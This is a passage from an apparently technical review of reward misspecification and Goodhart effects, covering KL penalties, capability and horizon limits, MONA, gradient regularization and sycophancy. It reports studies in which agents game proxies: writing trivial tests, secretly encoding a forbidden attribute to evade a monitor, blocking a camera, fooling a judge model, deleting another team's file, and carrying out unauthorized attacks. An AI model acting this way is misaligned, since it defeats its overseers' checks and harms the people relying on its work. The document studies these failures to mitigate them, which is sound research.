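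The objection is right that constraints still need good measures. If the factory owner limits machine wear but forgets the workers' health, the optimizer can take resources from their health instead. A learned cost model is also a proxy. Raising its multiplier selects more strongly for answers with low measured costs, including harmful answers that the model wrongly scores as safe. Dai and colleagues' testers found answers that refused a request but still gave harmful information.

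A threshold on cost can be easier for developers to set than a penalty weight. To choose a weight, developers must know how much reward an additional unit of cost is worth. If a retrained reward model's scores are twice as large, the weight must double to preserve the same balance. The threshold can stay the same because the Lagrange multiplier adjusts to the new scale.

A threshold is easiest to state when the measure has a meaningful reference point, such as the one the safety labels provide in Safe RLHF. Latham and Moharrami explain that preference comparisons alone don't provide a reference point, because they determine only differences between scores. Requiring a policy to be at least as good as the base policy avoids this problem, since that requirement also depends only on differences. Proxy points are much harder to state, because finding them requires evaluating true reward.

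A trade-off is more natural when every improvement matters and no level is clearly sufficient. Even then, developers can set a provisional threshold and check the final multiplier, which estimates how much reward they would gain by loosening the threshold by one unit. If that gain seems too large or too small, they can change the threshold, although the gain is still measured in proxy reward.

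## Limiting capability and planning horizon

Constraints on separate measures work only if developers know what to measure. Developers can instead limit the optimizer's abilities by using a smaller network, training it for less time, giving it coarser controls or poorer sensors, or having it plan only a few steps ahead. A weaker optimizer is less likely to find the proxy's errors, but also less likely to find good solutions.

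### Larger agents, lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of many sizes on nine misspecified proxies and scored them on the true reward. Their four environments were a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The largest networks in each environment had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others used a different measure of the same goal, or measured the goal in only part of the environment.

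For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks earned less true reward. For four of those five, true reward fell suddenly at a particular network size, and the agents' behavior visibly changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

One phase transition occurred in the highway on-ramp task from the earlier comparison of penalties. The proxy in this task is average speed, and the true reward is a short commute. Smaller agents merged, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway, while larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

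This exploit works because a stopped car lowers the average speed by a fixed amount, however long it waits, while its delay can grow without limit. Suppose 20 cars each have 2,000 meters to drive. If the agent's car merges, all 20 average 20 meters per second and take 100 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for ten minutes, the other 19 average 24 meters per second and take 83 seconds. Counting the stopped car, the average speed rises to 22.8 meters per second, but the average commute rises to at least 109 seconds. Standing still is easy, and Pan and colleagues don't explain why only the larger networks settled on it.

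They also varied three other abilities:

- Longer training in Riverraid raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true reward. The proxy was too lenient about jerky movement, which had done no harm when only network size varied.
- Finer control of acceleration in traffic lowered the true reward and left the proxy score about the same.
- More infection testing in the outbreak, which gives the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy.

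Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward across repeated runs of the same policy, but agents still exploited some of them. Part of the variation between runs comes from chance, which the agent can't control, so this correlation poorly predicts the effect of optimizing the proxy.

### What the counts leave open

One of the five declines depends on whose interests define the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger agents reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward in their version of this task. The larger agents did better by that standard.

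Greater ability raised the true reward in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting but the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew more skillfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

The researchers designed all nine proxies to be wrong, so the counts don't measure how often greater capability lowers true reward in practice. But a trend among small agents can be a bad guide to larger ones, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a policy's distance from a trusted, smaller policy could reveal a problem. They measured how often each of three detectors scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

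### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, answers the question of how good a proxy must be before full capability is safe, for rewards that depend only on outcomes. An untrained robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, while an extremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward. The paper defines catastrophe as true value below a threshold between the values these two robots achieve.

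Its toy case has infinitely many possible outcomes. Each outcome has a small probability $p$ of being safe, with a true reward of 1, and otherwise has a true reward of 0. Each also has a probability $1/L$ of being attainable, depending on circumstances the designers don't know. A fully capable agent knows which outcomes are attainable and brings about the one with the highest proxy score.

Now assign every outcome at random to one of $L$ groups, and suppose that only the outcomes in one group turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly all of them. Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability $p$. Raising this probability to $v$ takes at least

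$$D=v\log_2\frac vp+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}$$

bits of information about the true reward, which is the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities. The groups have nothing in common, so the proxy needs at least $L\times D$ bits in total.

For example, if one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the target is 90%, each group takes 8.5 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. If one in a billion is attainable, it needs about a gigabyte.

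The general theorem has the same form. It replaces $1/L$ with the average probability with which a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and $p$ with the average true reward from maximizing an uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation.

A gigabyte is not too much information to specify. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers from the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designers would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But $D$ measures the information needed to identify a safe outcome, which may be far less than the information needed to describe one completely. The two amounts are close only if safe outcomes are an extraordinarily small fraction of all outcomes. That may be true when outcomes are detailed records of the future,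 but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The bound also depends on the designers not knowing what the agent will be able to do. If the agent could bring about any outcome, a proxy that ranked one safe outcome highest would be enough. The theorem assumes that the designers fix the proxy in advance and can't adapt it to the environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continued feedback might avoid the problem.

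### Whether outcomes have anything in common

The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, an assumption Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Learning that one blackout is bad would then provide no information about a blackout that starts a second later. But reward models are useful because they generalize between similar cases.

A second version of the theorem assumes that outcomes form known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, but it now depends on the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cluster.

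How much this changes depends on which outcomes are attainable together. In the toy case, let one outcome in 1,000 be attainable and let each cluster contain 1,000 outcomes. If a cluster's outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, the bound is still 8,500 bits. If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach some outcome in a given cluster 63% of the time, and the bound falls to about 13 bits. (Thirteen bits might not be enough, since this is only a lower bound.)

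Marklund and colleagues favor the first possibility because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is reasonable for outcomes that differ in trivial details, but less convincing for a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running", which an agent might achieve in one way when another is impossible. The case for an astronomical information requirement therefore depends on how narrow the clusters are. The paper leaves more realistic forms of generalization to future work.

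### Goldilocks' Law

When the proxy carries little information, designers can still limit how strongly the agent pursues it. Marklund and colleagues use the KL-penalized objective from the first section, applied to whole policies instead of outputs. The starting point is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, meaning those with the highest expected true value, $V_0$, before anyone knows the environment or the true reward.

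The "Goldilocks' Law" states that for any information budget $K>0$, some proxy carrying at most $K$ bits and some pressure $\lambda>0$ raise true value above $V_0$. It requires only that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in true value once the environment and the true reward are known.

The proof constructs a suitable proxy,

$$\hat r=\eta\,r+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is normally distributed and independent of the true reward. Making $\eta$ small reduces the information as far as desired. The covariance rule then gives the effect of the first bit of pressure. Independent noise contributes nothing on average, so

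$$\left.\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0}=\eta\times(\text{average variance of true value across the starting policies}).$$

This is positive, so a sufficiently small pressure must improve on $V_0$.

The theorem guarantees that an improvement exists, but it may be small. If $\eta=0.01$ and the average variance is 0.04, true value initially rises by only 0.0004 per unit of $\lambda$. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure. Its proxy is chosen for convenience, whereas developers have to work with whatever errors their own proxy has. Proxy B in the five-output example contains a good deal of information about the true reward, yet even light pressure on it lowers true value.

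The agent in this theorem knows the environment completely and solves its objective exactly, so it isn't weak in the way that Pan and colleagues' small networks are. Only the penalty keeps it near the starting mixture. Marklund and colleagues interpret both such penalties and early stopping as limits on what an agent learns about its environment. But the theorem supports moderate optimization pressure more directly than it supports building less able agents.

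### Planning less far ahead

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better by planning less far ahead, because errors in the model accumulate over a long plan. Shortening the plan reduces this error but ignores later rewards.

A simple bound makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designers judge the agent with a discount factor $\gamma$, which corresponds to an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The agent plans with a lower discount factor and so with a shorter horizon $h$. If the model's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the agent's loss relative to the best policy is at most

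$$(H-h)+2\varepsilon\,h(h-1).$$

The first term covers the rewards that the agent ignores, and the second covers the model's errors. The bound is lowest at $h=\tfrac12+\tfrac1{4\varepsilon}$. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the best horizon is about 50 steps, which lowers the bound from 99 to about 75. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the formula gives a horizon longer than 100 steps, so planning fewer than 100 steps ahead would only raise the bound. These guarantees are loose, since no policy can earn more than 100, but they show why the right horizon depends on the model's accuracy.

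That argument applies when the model has errors but the reward is correct. Karwowski and colleagues found that with misspecified rewards, shorter horizons only slightly reduced the drops in true value. A short horizon removes the incentive for exploits whose rewards come late, but a proxy can also mismeasure immediate results.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent that ignores the future altogether is of little use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to supply the foresight separately. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step:

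$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing the action's consequences.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Any valid tests earn a reward of 1, and the program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough or 1 if they are trivial. The overseer adds 0.3 for thorough tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares total rewards, which are 1.9 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests despite the bonus. MONA compares only the rewards for the first step, which are 1.3 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so it favors thorough tests.

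Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar task and two others:

- In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code. The reward for the tests covered their validity and correctness, but not how much of the problem they covered.
- In a loan task, the same kind of model rewrote an application and then decided whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality helped predict the right answer, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. The exploit was to encode the nationality secretly in the first step and use it in the second.
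- In a grid world, an agent earned reward for pushing a block into a hole. By blocking the camera that recorded this, it could earn the reward twice.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the exploit in all three tasks, and MONA did not. In the programming task, ordinary training led to tests that all had the same correct answer, so the code could pass them trivially. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on high-quality held-out tests. MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-out tests, on average over ten training runs. Noisy approval could still work well, but the exploits could return when approval depended on actual outcomes.

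These tasks are deliberately simple, and two have only two steps. MONA also does not prevent one-step exploits, such as flattering answers. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. A model that picked up a tendency to cheat elsewhere in training may still cheat, because MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would add.

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn from the eventual success of a strategy its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A human overseer could not have predicted how good it was. They accept losing such discoveries to avoid harmful strategies that are equally hard to understand. In early 2025 they advised against training current systems this way, because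 they considered the risks from those systems limited.

### Capable models that seldom cheat

Greater capability doesn't always mean more reward hacking. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, while those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

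This comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and safety training. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods matter. Rates also vary within one company. Gray Swan found 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A capable model may cheat less simply because it can complete the task honestly. A model that rarely cheats can still produce low true value, since one serious exploit can do more harm than many minor ones.

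Whether agents cheat also depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents running on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer's newer model can also misbehave more than its older ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

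A cleaner test varies model size and keeps the training method fixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) does this with four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based grid worlds. In one, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The smaller models ended with a true reward near 0. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a true reward of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. At 14 billion, the true reward was about 25 and the observed reward about 40, although training had not fully converged.

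Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that the gap between the two rewards persisted. By these rounded figures, it was about 15 points at both larger sizes. But the true reward rose, so restricting developers to a smaller model would have lowered true value, even though the larger one still used the exploit. In a second grid world, larger models brought no such benefit. An agent was supposed to drive laps but could collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both did this and earned a true reward near 0 out of a possible 50 or so.

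Two much larger models with no training on this task behaved very differently. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, drove the laps and earned a true reward of 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters, earned −9.1, and allowing it equally long responses did not help.

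## When restriction lowers true value or fails to raise it

Restrictions lower true value when they keep the optimizer from better outcomes. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, for example, lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average. A restriction lowers true value or fails to raise it under four conditions: the proxy is accurate where the optimizer is heading, the base policy already has the fault the restriction is meant to prevent, the restriction removes the wrong option, or the objective already accounts for uncertainty about the goal.

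### When the proxy is accurate where the optimizer is heading

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives two outputs the relative probability

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the base policy writes one correct proof for every 1,000 flawed ones, correct proofs become more likely than flawed ones only when they score more than $\beta\log1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, higher. Requiring this margin is a useful safeguard when the proxy is unreliable, but it only slows learning when the score comes from a proof checker.

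Several developers have therefore dropped the penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on mathematics without it. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

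*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a controlled comparison, which these choices do not provide. It reports results for two Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule that compared the final answer with the right one or from a small language model acting as judge. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, and its last column is for a method described below.

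| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and barely lowered the larger model's. When the reward came from the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Without regularization, models learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had been given the right answer. The task and the models were the same in both cases, so the penalty's value depended on the reward.

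A weak enough penalty is nearly the same as none, so the 8-point loss comes from the particular strength used. Developers can see the loss and reduce the penalty when the task is checkable, but not when the true reward is hidden, which is also when they most need the penalty.

Even a rule-based reward can be a poor proxy. The one in these experiments also gave points for formatting, and unregularized training concentrated on those easier points. On MATH, a harder benchmark, unregularized training first improved accuracy in all question categories and then reduced it in the hard ones. In categories where the base model had been right less than 20% of the time, accuracy was 15.2% after 250 steps and 14.3% after 1,000.

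Restriction can also reduce gains in true value when the proxy is a learned reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a method that discourages answers unlike the reward model's training data reached a peak gold score of 0.96, against 1.20 for ordinary PPO, which is less restricted. The researchers were testing a rival method of their own, so they may not have found the best settings for the method that scored 0.96.

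### Seeking flat optima instead of staying close

*Gradient regularization* lets the policy move any distance but steers it away from places where the proxy's value changes steeply with the policy's parameters. If $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\nabla J$ its gradient with respect to those parameters, training maximizes

$$J-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

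The argument for this assumes that very similar answers have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores two such answers very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A sharp peak in the proxy is therefore suspicious, while a broad one might be real. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns this into a bound. Suppose the true rewards of answers within a distance $\delta$ differ by at most $L\delta$, and let $P$ be the probability that two answers from the policy are that close but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart. If $K>L\delta$, the proxy's average loss at predicting preferences exceeds the true reward's by at least

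$$2\left(s(K)-s(L\delta)\right)^2P,$$

where $s$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With $K=3$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.022 nats.

In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to make the gradient smaller. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

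Gradient regularization had the highest accuracy in every row of the table above. It also did best with learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With it, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularization. The same model, GPT-4.1 Nano, supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test can't reveal errors in that model's preferences.

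The theory is less well supported than the results. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models choose discrete tokens. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward is not smooth in any obvious sense. The paper also acknowledges that the method might favor a broad, flat region of wrong answers if the proxy had one.

The reference resets described earlier also relax the restriction. If each round between resets reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the policy by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ again, and after $i$ rounds

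$$\pi_i\propto\pi_0\,e^{i\hat r/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$. In a summarization test, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty, however weak, matched that result. The paper attributes this to the path training takes, because the gradient shrinks late in each round. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from resets (82.0% against 82.5%).

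### Penalizing only doubtful samples

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, keep the KL penalty but apply it to only about 10% of samples. They train image generators, where the proxy is typically an object detector or a program that reads text in the image. They argue that the penalty is needed only where the proxy is wrong, and that elsewhere it holds back improvement.

To find doubtful images, the method compares each image's rank in its batch under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets an uncertainty score of 0.60. The method penalizes the images with the highest uncertainty scores. It also resets the reference policy from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

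In the main test, the proxy was GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, colors and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore model people's preferences between images. The two middle columns differ only in the KL penalty.

| Measure | Base model | No penalty | KL penalty | GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the proxy) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 6.91 | 10.17 | 9.27 |
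| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.06 | 22.50 | 22.34 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 15.91 | 21.73 | 24.95 |

He and colleagues conclude that GARDO avoids reward hacking without giving up the speed of unpenalized training. That is true of the GenEval score, and GARDO avoided most of the damage to the other measures. But the ordinary KL penalty did better on both preference models, where GARDO ended slightly below the base model. Someone who mainly wants attractive images would therefore prefer the ordinary penalty, but it left the GenEval score 13 points lower, which matters more to someone who mainly wants accurate images.

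A counting test gives clearer evidence that restriction can forfeit a gain, because the number of objects in an image is either right or wrong. The researchers trained models on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained under a strong KL penalty 9%, one under a weaker penalty 27%, one with no penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. The strong penalty largely preserved the base model's inability to count. The weaker penalty barely lowered accuracy on ten objects, but it lowered accuracy on one to nine from 77% to 56%.

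### When the base policy already has the fault

Staying close to the base policy protects true value only to the extent that the base policy's behavior is good. Otherwise even the lightest optimization can lower true value, as it did under proxy B in the five-output example. Sycophancy can also arise this way.

Shapira and colleagues consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that endorse it, and $\Delta$ the average proxy score of endorsing answers minus that of correcting ones. Under light optimization pressure $\lambda$, the covariance rule gives

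$$\text{change in endorsement}\approx\lambda\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

If $p=0.3$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, endorsement rises by about 2 percentage points. If the base policy endorses the belief only 1% of the time ($p=0.01$), endorsement rises by 0.1 points. A base policy that rarely endorses the belief therefore offers real protection, which is weakest when the policy endorses the belief about half the time.

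Whenever $\Delta$ is positive, some range of pressures starting at zero makes sycophancy worse. Weakening the optimizer shrinks the increase without reversing it. The best-of-n tests described earlier confirmed the predicted direction. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its pre-RLHF predecessor.

They trace the fault to the people who compare answers. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds with which people prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose people prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. Endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about $-0.09$, so light optimization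 reduces sycophancy, whereas developers who only count wins would predict an increase.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\lambda\hat r}$ over the base policy's endorsing and correcting answers. The correction subtracts

$$c=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\lambda\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the score of every endorsing answer. When $c$ is positive, it makes the two groups' average weights equal, so optimization leaves their shares where they started. The correction needs a reliable way to detect endorsement, which an optimizer might learn to evade, and they have not tested it.

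Even if it works perfectly, this correction only restores the base policy's level of sycophancy. If the base policy endorses a false belief in 60% of its responses to a prompt, so does the corrected one. Reducing that rate to 5% would require a KL divergence of at least 0.70 nats on that prompt, and a limit of 0.1 nats would keep the rate above about 38%, however good the reward. To remove a fault from the base policy, developers have to let the optimizer move away from that policy, using a reward that favors removing the fault.

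### When a ban removes the wrong option

Suppose an optimizer can choose among three options. Option A has a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of 6. Option B has a proxy score of 9 and a true reward of −5. Option C is a cautious choice with a proxy score of 4 and a true reward of 3. The optimizer picks A. The developers audit the result, see that A's proxy score overstates its true reward, and ban A. The optimizer then picks B, and the true reward falls from 6 to −5 while the proxy score falls by only one point.

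Banning B as well would leave C, with a true reward of 3. True value goes from 6 to −5 to 3 as the developers add rules, so it is still lower with both bans than with none. The ban on A also lowers true value under gentler optimization. If the base policy produces all three options equally often, exponential reweighting with $\lambda=1$ gives a true value of 3.0 before the ban and −4.9 after it.

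If an optimizer always takes the option with the highest proxy score, banning that option helps exactly when the option with the next-highest score has a higher true reward. Banning an overrated or even harmful option can therefore lower true value, because the next one may be worse. If higher scores go with higher true rewards on average, banning the top option with no other information lowers expected true value. Developers need to know something about what the optimizer will do instead, and they can often find out by running it with the ban in place before deploying it.

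Economists know a general form of this problem as the *theory of the second best*, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Suppose we want to maximize $V(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ subject to a resource constraint $\Phi(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$. Writing subscripts for partial derivatives, the best interior point satisfies

$$\frac{V_i}{V_n}=\frac{\Phi_i}{\Phi_n}\qquad\text{for every } i<n.$$

Each condition says that the rate at which we would willingly trade one quantity for another matches the rate at which resources allow it. Now suppose that something prevents the first condition from holding and forces

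$$\frac{V_1}{V_n}=k\,\frac{\Phi_1}{\Phi_n},\qquad k\neq1.$$

The theorem states that at the best point still available, the other conditions generally fail too, even though we could still satisfy them. As a corollary, when several conditions fail, restoring only some of them may raise $V$, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A two-variable example shows why. Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances of two settings from their ideal values, with

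$$V=-u^2-v^2-uv.$$

The best choice is $u=v=0$. But if $u$ is stuck at $-1$, setting $v=0$ gives $V=-1$, while $v=0.5$ gives $V=-0.75$. Moving $v$ from $0.5$ back to zero therefore lowers $V$. This happens because of the interaction term $uv$, without which $v=0$ would be best for any $u$.

The connection to misspecified objectives is an analogy, since A and B are discrete options and the theorem concerns derivatives. The best outcome is guaranteed if the proxy is right and the optimizer is free to maximize it. If the proxy is wrong, full optimization may no longer be desirable, which is the basic case for restricting the optimizer. The same reasoning applies to partial repairs. The proxy overrates A by 4 points and B by 14, so banning A removes the smaller error but leads the optimizer to choose B, where the error is larger. The theorem implies only that a repair's effect depends on the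 faults that remain, not that partial repairs usually do harm.

### When the objective already includes the uncertainty

Developers may know that they are uncertain about the goal and give the optimizer a list of candidate rewards $r_i$ with probabilities $p_i$. A policy's expected true value is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i p_i r_i\Big],$$

so the optimizer should maximize the average reward. Any further restriction removes policies from the comparison, and the best of fewer policies can't have a higher expected value than the best of all of them.

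*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) defends this conclusion in a case where it looks wrong. A robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to a reward of 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9% to the same reward for each turn on the right. Maximizing expected reward means going left and staying there forever, as if the second possibility didn't exist. This earns 0.501 per turn on average, while walking back and forth between the two ends earns 0.25, because the robot spends half its turns in the middle, where it earns nothing. Even someone who cared only about the right square would choose the policy of going to the likelier side if they did not yet know which side that would be.

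The robot compromises between candidate goals only when a compromise has the highest expected reward. Armstrong adds a square that earns 0.7 if the first candidate is correct and 0.5 if the second is. Its expected reward is 0.60, so the robot goes there. If another square earned 1.5 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second, its expected reward would be 0.70 and the robot would choose it, even though this harms the less likely goal.

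He argues that we need not be unduly afraid of such maximization if four conditions hold:

1. The optimizer uses the probability-weighted average of the candidates, not just the most likely one.
2. The ideal reward is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unfairly low. A learning method that favors simple rewards would violate this, since what people want is probably complicated.
3. The candidates are on comparable scales. Otherwise, a candidate that offers enormous rewards for something easy will dominate the average.
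4. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the candidates include them. Twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as some of each.

If returns diminish even slightly on each side and there is some discounting of the future, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever. Much of the intuition that it should hedge may therefore be a belief about the goal, which belongs in the reward rather than in a restriction on the robot.

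Maximizing a single proxy without restriction is the right choice in the special case where its errors average out. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction. If every correction is just as likely as its opposite, the expected correction is zero and the optimizer should maximize the proxy.

People who worry about misspecification expect that maximizing the proxy hard will do worse than some default policy, so they don't believe in this symmetry. Their expectation is information the optimizer can use. Suppose full optimization raises the proxy by 10, and the correction to that gain is equally likely to be −20, −5, 5 or 20. The expected true gain is 10. If we learn that the true gain is negative, only the −20 correction remains possible, and the expected true gain becomes −10. The optimizer then rejects full optimization without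 any added restriction. But as a commenter pointed out, it may just switch to a different extreme policy, because learning that one policy fails reveals little about others unless their errors are related. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't do much.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) argues more generally that any good reason to prefer a cautious rule, such as maximizing the worst case over candidates, can be included in the average and weighed against other considerations. A worst-case rule doesn't weigh considerations, so if one quantity is already at a disastrous level, the rule may sacrifice any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of repairing it. A commenter's example limits the claim. If an opponent has placed landmines to maximize the chance that we drive over a live one, and we can't predict where they are, we should plan for the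 worst placement and randomize our path. Averaging over fixed probabilities would miss this.

### When the true goal is missing from the candidates

The essay *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* disputes an earlier version of Armstrong's argument. It questions whether a weighted average of somewhat wrong rewards is safe to maximize without limit, since the average is usually somewhat wrong too. The guarantee holds if the probabilities used as weights are right. A common weaker assumption is that the true reward is on the list of candidates, but the world, and perhaps human values, may be too complicated for any list a machine can use.

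Having the true reward on the list isn't enough either. Suppose every reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.3. An option worth 0 on the true reward and 1 on all the others has a weighted average of 0.70. An option worth 1 on the true reward and 0.5 on the others averages 0.65, so the optimizer picks the first option and gets no true value. Only a weight above one half rules this out in general, because the best option for the true reward then always outscores an option worth 0 on it.

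In the comments on *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed that the true goal has to be among the candidates, and said he was trying to define the goal by a procedure that guarantees this. He also replied that the sacrifice in such examples depends on rewards being roughly linear. If the candidates assign a steep loss whenever something essential disappears, the optimizer has a strong incentive to preserve it. The concern about overlap in the essay supports the same conclusion, since plausible candidates learned from the same evidence should agree about much.

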